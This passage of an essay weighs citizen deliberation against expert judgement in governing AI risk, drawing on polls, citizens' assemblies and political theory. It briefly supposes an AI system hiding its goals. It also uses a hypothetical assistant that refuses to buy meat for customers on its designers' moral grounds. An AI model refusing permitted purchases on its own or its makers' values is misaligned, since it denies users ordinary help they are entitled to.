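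Landemore relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a random group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individual ones. The best ones often think alike and get stuck in the same place. The theorem has several conditions:

- The problem is too hard for any one person to solve reliably.
- Everyone in the group is competent enough to make some progress.
- Whenever the group is stuck on an imperfect solution, someone can see an improvement.
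- The group is fairly large, and its members come from a large and varied pool.

The members must also agree on which of two solutions is better once they have seen both. Landemore adds that nobody knows in advance which perspectives a country will need, so it should include everyone or choose people by lot.

Page has a similar result for predictions:

(error of the average prediction)² = average of the squared individual errors − variance of the predictions

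Suppose AI agents will break into 100 companies next year. Three experts predict 120, 125 and 130, and three citizens predict 60, 110 and 160. Two of the citizens are further off than any of the experts, but the citizens' average of 110 is closer than the experts' average of 125 because the citizens' errors partly cancel out. If the citizens had all read the same alarming article and predicted 160, 180 and 200, their average would be 180. Their predictions would still vary, but they would all be too high, so the errors wouldn't cancel out.

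Votes work in much the same way, according to a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet. If 10,001 citizens vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. The majority of a panel of 15 independent experts, each with a 70% chance of being right, will be right about 95% of the time. But if each citizen has only a 49% chance, the majority of citizens will be right about 2% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, note that real voters almost never meet the theorem's original conditions, although weaker versions exist. They add that supporters of expert rule can also apply the theorem, by letting only experts vote.

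Critics of democracy doubt that voters' errors cancel out. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters make systematic mistakes about economics, such as underestimating the benefits of trade. If most voters are wrong in the same direction, adding more voters doesn't correct the error. Voters may also lack basic experience of AI. In a February 2026 survey, about half of US adults said they did not use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*.

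Another objection is that diversity is useless without relevant knowledge. A farmer and a hairdresser may see the world differently, but neither perspective helps determine whether an AI model is hiding its goals. If nobody in the group can see an improvement, Hong and Page's theorem doesn't apply. The mathematician Abigail Thompson goes further and argues that the theorem's assumptions nearly guarantee its conclusion, so it provides little evidence about real groups.

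Landemore's argument is weak for estimates of extinction risk because it requires group members to recognise a better answer, and FRI's two groups never agreed on whose arguments were better. The argument is much stronger for questions about how a rule would affect people. Nurses, teachers and truck drivers know things about their work that AI researchers don't, and can often tell when a proposal would fail. The argument also supports including more kinds of experts on a panel.

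### Do the public and the experts want different things?

Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions in 2024 and published the results in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The experts lived in the US and had written or presented work at one of 21 AI conferences.

| View | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
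| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | about 60% | 56% |
| Little or no confidence that the government will regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |

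Citizens and experts disagree sharply about whether AI will be good for the country, but much less about regulation. They might therefore support many of the same laws, although people who want more regulation may not want the same kind.

Who counts as an expert also affects the results. Among the experts, 63% of men but 36% of women expected a positive effect on the country. If equal numbers of men and women had answered, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%. That is still about three times the public's figure, so the shortage of women explains only a small part of the difference between experts and the public.

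In the survey, experts were far more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%), perhaps because they knew more about self-driving vehicles. The public was more likely to expect job losses among musicians, teachers and doctors. The survey doesn't show which group is right, and researchers will only be able to check these predictions over the next two decades.

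The public has since become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In June 2026, 71% of US adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). About half (52%) were more concerned than excited about AI, almost the same share as in 2024.

Citizens are more worried about AI than experts in some studies and less worried in others. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), members of the public gave a median chance of 35% that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. But *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a study in which US voters considered society-wide risks from AI more likely and more serious than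 AI experts did. A government that handed the decision to citizens could not safely assume that they would be stricter.

People can also tell pollsters they want things that may not be compatible. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and that most also thought the US must develop it faster than China. Both could happen if China slowed down too. Respondents didn't have to choose between the two goals, but a government that can't count on China slowing down does.

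Experts and the public differ over jobs policy as well as predictions. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts strongly preferred targeted measures such as retraining. The public supported these but also liked a government job guarantee and a universal basic income. Economists may know more about what such programmes cost, but that doesn't settle how much financial security people should have.

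Many citizens would rather leave regulation to experts. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, asked Americans to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, and 17% trusted none of the options. These answers give experts some democratic support, but they don't show which experts people had in mind, or whether people would still trust them after hearing Hinton and LeCun contradict each other.

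### What happens when citizens study the question

An ordinary poll records what people think before they have had much reason to study a subject. The political scientist James Fishkin developed an alternative at Stanford called the deliberative poll. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together in small groups. The participants question competing experts and then answer the survey again. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which uses such polls as a standard for judging AI's influence on people's opinions, reports that participants often learn a lot and that their average opinions can change considerably. Participants may also become less polarised on complicated policy issues.

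This method is designed for cases where experts disagree. South Korea used it in one such case in 2017, when the government had to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which President Moon Jae-in had promised to cancel. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes how organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, again after presentations and study materials, and finally after a three-day meeting. At first about 37% of the 471 participants wanted to resume construction, 28% wanted to stop it and the rest were undecided. By the end 59.5% wanted to resume, and Moon accepted the result. Engineers had decades of experience with similar reactors, but a panel on superintelligence would have no such record to examine.

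Citizens' panels on AI have mostly dealt with less extreme questions. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the US and another 52 from Colorado, with control groups. They discussed proposals from Colorado's AI law, which covers software that makes decisions about people, not generative AI. In Ireland, 24 people met between September and December 2024 to consider AI in healthcare. They asked for strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

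Participants in a discussion of AI on vTaiwan, a Taiwanese platform for public consultation, rated five statements before and after deliberating. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 53.1% changed their rating of a statement that AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, while 30.0% changed their rating of a statement that the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. These figures don't show whether the participants' new opinions were better.

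The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland who met for four days in November 2025. They spent the first day learning about AI and then wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, long-term funding for research and labels for work made by humans. Human extinction was not one of their five main issues, but they wanted to limit how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. In a survey of 734 people before the assembly, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable.

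The choice of host matters too, because even if citizens are chosen fairly by lot, somebody has to choose the experts who address them. The EPFL AI Center is part of a university that does AI research, and one of the assembly's requests was for more stable research funding. The participants may have reached that view independently, but an assembly hosted by a trade union or an AI safety group might have heard different speakers.

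Discussion can also move people in different directions depending on what they already know. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, at a Harvard event on existential risk, 60% of the people with little previous knowledge raised their estimates and none lowered them. The self-described experts who changed their estimates all lowered them. The published statistics suggest that about nine newcomers changed their estimates, and the audience was self-selected. But if newcomers react to hearing the arguments for the first time and experts react to finer points, the conclusions of a four-day assembly might reflect an early stage of learning rather than a settled judgement.

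Taking part may also make people think more highly of public participation. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), researchers asked participants before and after online discussions whether the public had useful insights into how AI assistants should answer difficult questions. The share who said yes rose after every discussion. Participants may have been impressed by what others contributed, or just pleased to be asked.

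Governments have not always acted on such exercises. Ireland held a referendum on abortion in 2018 after a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitution, but it has moved more slowly on AI. A parliamentary committee first asked for a citizens' assembly on AI in a report with 85 recommendations, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee repeated the request in its second report in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A university had invited the Swiss participants, who could only hope that the authorities would receive their proposals well.

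Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute describes an Industry-Wide Forum in which companies including Meta support public deliberation about AI agents, so that they can take people's considered views into account in their products. The forum might influence a company quickly, but the company can ignore any advice it dislikes.

### How people react when experts disagree

An assembly on AI risk would have to tell its members that experts disagree, and experiments in other fields suggest that this would affect their views. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen surveyed about 1,000 Americans for *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy* (2014), varying how much scientists appeared to disagree. Even modest dissent lowered support for an environmental policy.

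Hearing that experts agree makes people more likely to accept the experts' view, though often only slightly. In a 2024 experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues told some participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. These participants then estimated the level of scientific agreement much more accurately and were slightly more likely to believe in climate change, but the message did not directly increase their support for public action.

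A similar message changed health behaviour. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues found in 2022 that many Czechs greatly underestimated how many doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines. When the researchers told people that about 90% of doctors trusted them, vaccination rose by roughly four percentage points, and the difference lasted at least nine months. Getting a vaccine is a personal choice about which doctors have clear expertise, whereas support for an AI law also depends on what people think of the government and how they weigh the costs.

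How someone describes uncertainty also affects trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people and found that giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more. They tested narrow ranges around facts such as unemployment figures. A range from 0.12% to 20% might damage trust much more.

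If people react to AI in the same way, an honest account of expert disagreement will probably reduce support for strict rules. That benefits whoever prefers the current policy, even if the evidence doesn't favour them. An organiser could reduce this effect by also telling participants what the experts agree on, and by asking participants what they would want to do if each side were right. Hiding the disagreement would be worse, since participants could discover it in a few minutes online and would then have good reason to distrust everything else they had been told.

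### Should people democratise AI?

Many writers want citizens to have more power over AI. Rose (2026) argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that Americans urgently want action but trust neither the federal government nor technology executives to take it, and that public input could help restore legitimacy. Isabelle Freiling, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, told KSL that leaving AI rules to AI companies would be like letting Exxon decide how to regulate oil. She wants broad public debate because AI affects groups differently. The Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to make citizens' deliberation central to international AI governance.

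In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) make one of the more radical proposals. They argue that AI governance treats political questions as technical ones and limits everyone but technical experts to symbolic consultation. Under their plan, governments would hold public consultations on low-risk uses of AI and convene citizens' panels on medium-risk ones. For high-risk uses, groups with a stake in the decision would share binding power, including vetoes.

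Vetoes make sense if the main danger is that a harmful system goes ahead. But Sahoo and Chhawacharia include companies among the groups that should take part, and a company with a veto could also block a shutdown. They admit that it is unclear how to identify representatives of affected communities or what makes them legitimate, whereas the answer for elected politicians is at least simple, since voters choose them.

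Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, rejects the demand for more public participation in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). He argues that many decisions about AI don't need the public's direct approval to be legitimate, and that legislatures, agencies and courts already govern much of the technology. Participation also takes time and money, so it can burden the people it is supposed to help and give more influence to those with time to spare. Participants may also overlook moral problems themselves. Himmelreich would prefer to democratize the agencies and officials that already make decisions.

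The Swiss assembly shows how a large time commitment can limit who takes part. The organisers wrote to 7,000 people, received 734 replies and found 177 people who were willing and available for four days. Of these volunteers, 49.2% were university-educated, compared with 44.0% of all respondents. The organisers adjusted the final draw, and the share fell to 37.5% among the 40 who attended, so careful design can correct some of the bias that worries Himmelreich. However, it can't correct for characteristics that nobody measured, such as interest in AI.

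Replacing citizens with AI models that imitate them doesn't seem to work yet, though it might save organisers money. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* built AI agents from the survey records of real respondents, but the agents reproduced neither the Korean panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed.

Himmelreich's first objection is convincing when a shop uses AI to manage its stock, but much less so when a company wants to build a system that might kill everyone. People who never use the company's products would also bear that risk, so they have a strong claim to a say in the decision. His point about existing institutions still applies, because these people could have their say through their elected representatives.

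### Whose values should an AI system follow?

Steingrüber and Baum consider a different decision: which values developers should build into AI systems. In the approach they call epistocratic, developers consult moral theories or experts in ethics. In a democratic approach, the people the system affects choose its rules. Reasonable people disagree about morality, and nobody can prove which moral view is correct, so experts can't justify imposing a rule just by showing that it is right. Supporters of democracy hope that a fair procedure can justify the rule instead.

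One argument for the democratic approach is that people know what is good for them better than ethicists do. Steingrüber and Baum reply that its supporters still need to show this, since people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests. Another argument is that developers who choose the rules coerce everyone else. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers think eating meat is wrong. This coerces nobody if customers can easily switch to another assistant or go to a shop, but the designers have real power over them if the assistant has become the only practical way to buy food. Governments could therefore prevent much of the coercion by making sure people can choose among several AI systems with different values.

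Experts could also use a rule for deciding under moral uncertainty, such as maximising "expected choiceworthiness", which weights each moral view by how likely it is to be true. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that buying meat is seriously wrong, with a value of −10, and a 70% chance that it is a harmless pleasure worth 2. The expected value of letting the assistant buy it is

0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 2 = −1.6

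Refusing has a value of zero, so the assistant should refuse, even though the experts think buying meat is probably fine. Different experts could choose different probabilities and values, and a customer who rejected their choices would have little reason to accept the result.

Democratic procedures have a similar problem, because somebody has to choose the voting rules before anyone can vote. People with very different values may also agree only on a few vague principles, leaving developers to fill in the details. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough alone and suggest combining them. For example, citizens could identify the considerations that matter, and experts could add important ones that citizens missed.

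Their solution to coercion works only for harms that people can avoid by choosing another product. Nobody can escape a dangerous AI system by using a different one, so decisions about catastrophic risk need a collective procedure, even if decisions about how polite an assistant should be don't.

### What elected politicians add

Elected politicians have a stronger claim to make such collective decisions than a panel of experts or 40 people chosen by lot, because voters chose them and can remove them. They also have to consider AI alongside everything else a government does, and can raise the money to enforce a law. Someone who accepts Estlund's objection to rule by experts therefore has a good reason to leave the final decision to elected politicians, even if those politicians know little about AI.

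Elected politicians may not decide well either. Voters can punish a minister for lost jobs or a visible accident, but they are unlikely to punish one for raising the chance of extinction from 1% to 2%, because they wouldn't notice the difference. Evidence from natural disasters suggests that elections can discourage prevention. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that US voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although they estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in future damage. An AI safety rule has the same political disadvantage, because its drawbacks appear immediately and voters can't see the harm it prevents.

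Members of a citizens' assembly don't face re-election, and the assembly dissolves after it reports, so they can more easily recommend something unpopular. But for the same reasons, nobody can hold them responsible if they are wrong.

Lobbyists also have more opportunity to influence politicians, who need money for campaigns. In August 2025, supporters of the AI industry, including Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. The public suspects that politicians will give in to this pressure or can't cope with the subject. In May 2026, two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026).

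Disagreement among experts makes these weaknesses worse, because it lets a politician choose the expert who supports what she already wanted to do. A senator who opposes regulation can quote LeCun, one who favours it can quote Hinton, and both will appear to follow the science. If every politician can find a distinguished supporter, voters cannot use that support to judge whether her policy is good.

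Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang (2025) examined the research that US congressional committees and think tanks cited across many policy areas, and found that the two parties relied on largely different science. That might partly reflect different priorities, since a committee on farming has little need for research on policing. But it also means a politician may seldom see the evidence her opponents find most convincing.

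Politicians in the same country can also emphasise different parts of what experts tell them. In September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee said that the government had concentrated on AI's benefits for growth, although it had taken important steps on some risks, especially to national security. The committee concentrated on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, and called for immediate action. A parliament with several committees at least makes it harder for ministers to hear only the advice they like.

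Legislators could make selective quotation harder by choosing witnesses jointly with their opponents and asking every witness the same questions. For example, the Senate subcommittee that heard Kokotajlo and Painter could have asked LeCun whether he would also accept mandatory incident reports. If he had said yes, a senator who quoted him against a ban would have found it harder to quote him against disclosure too.
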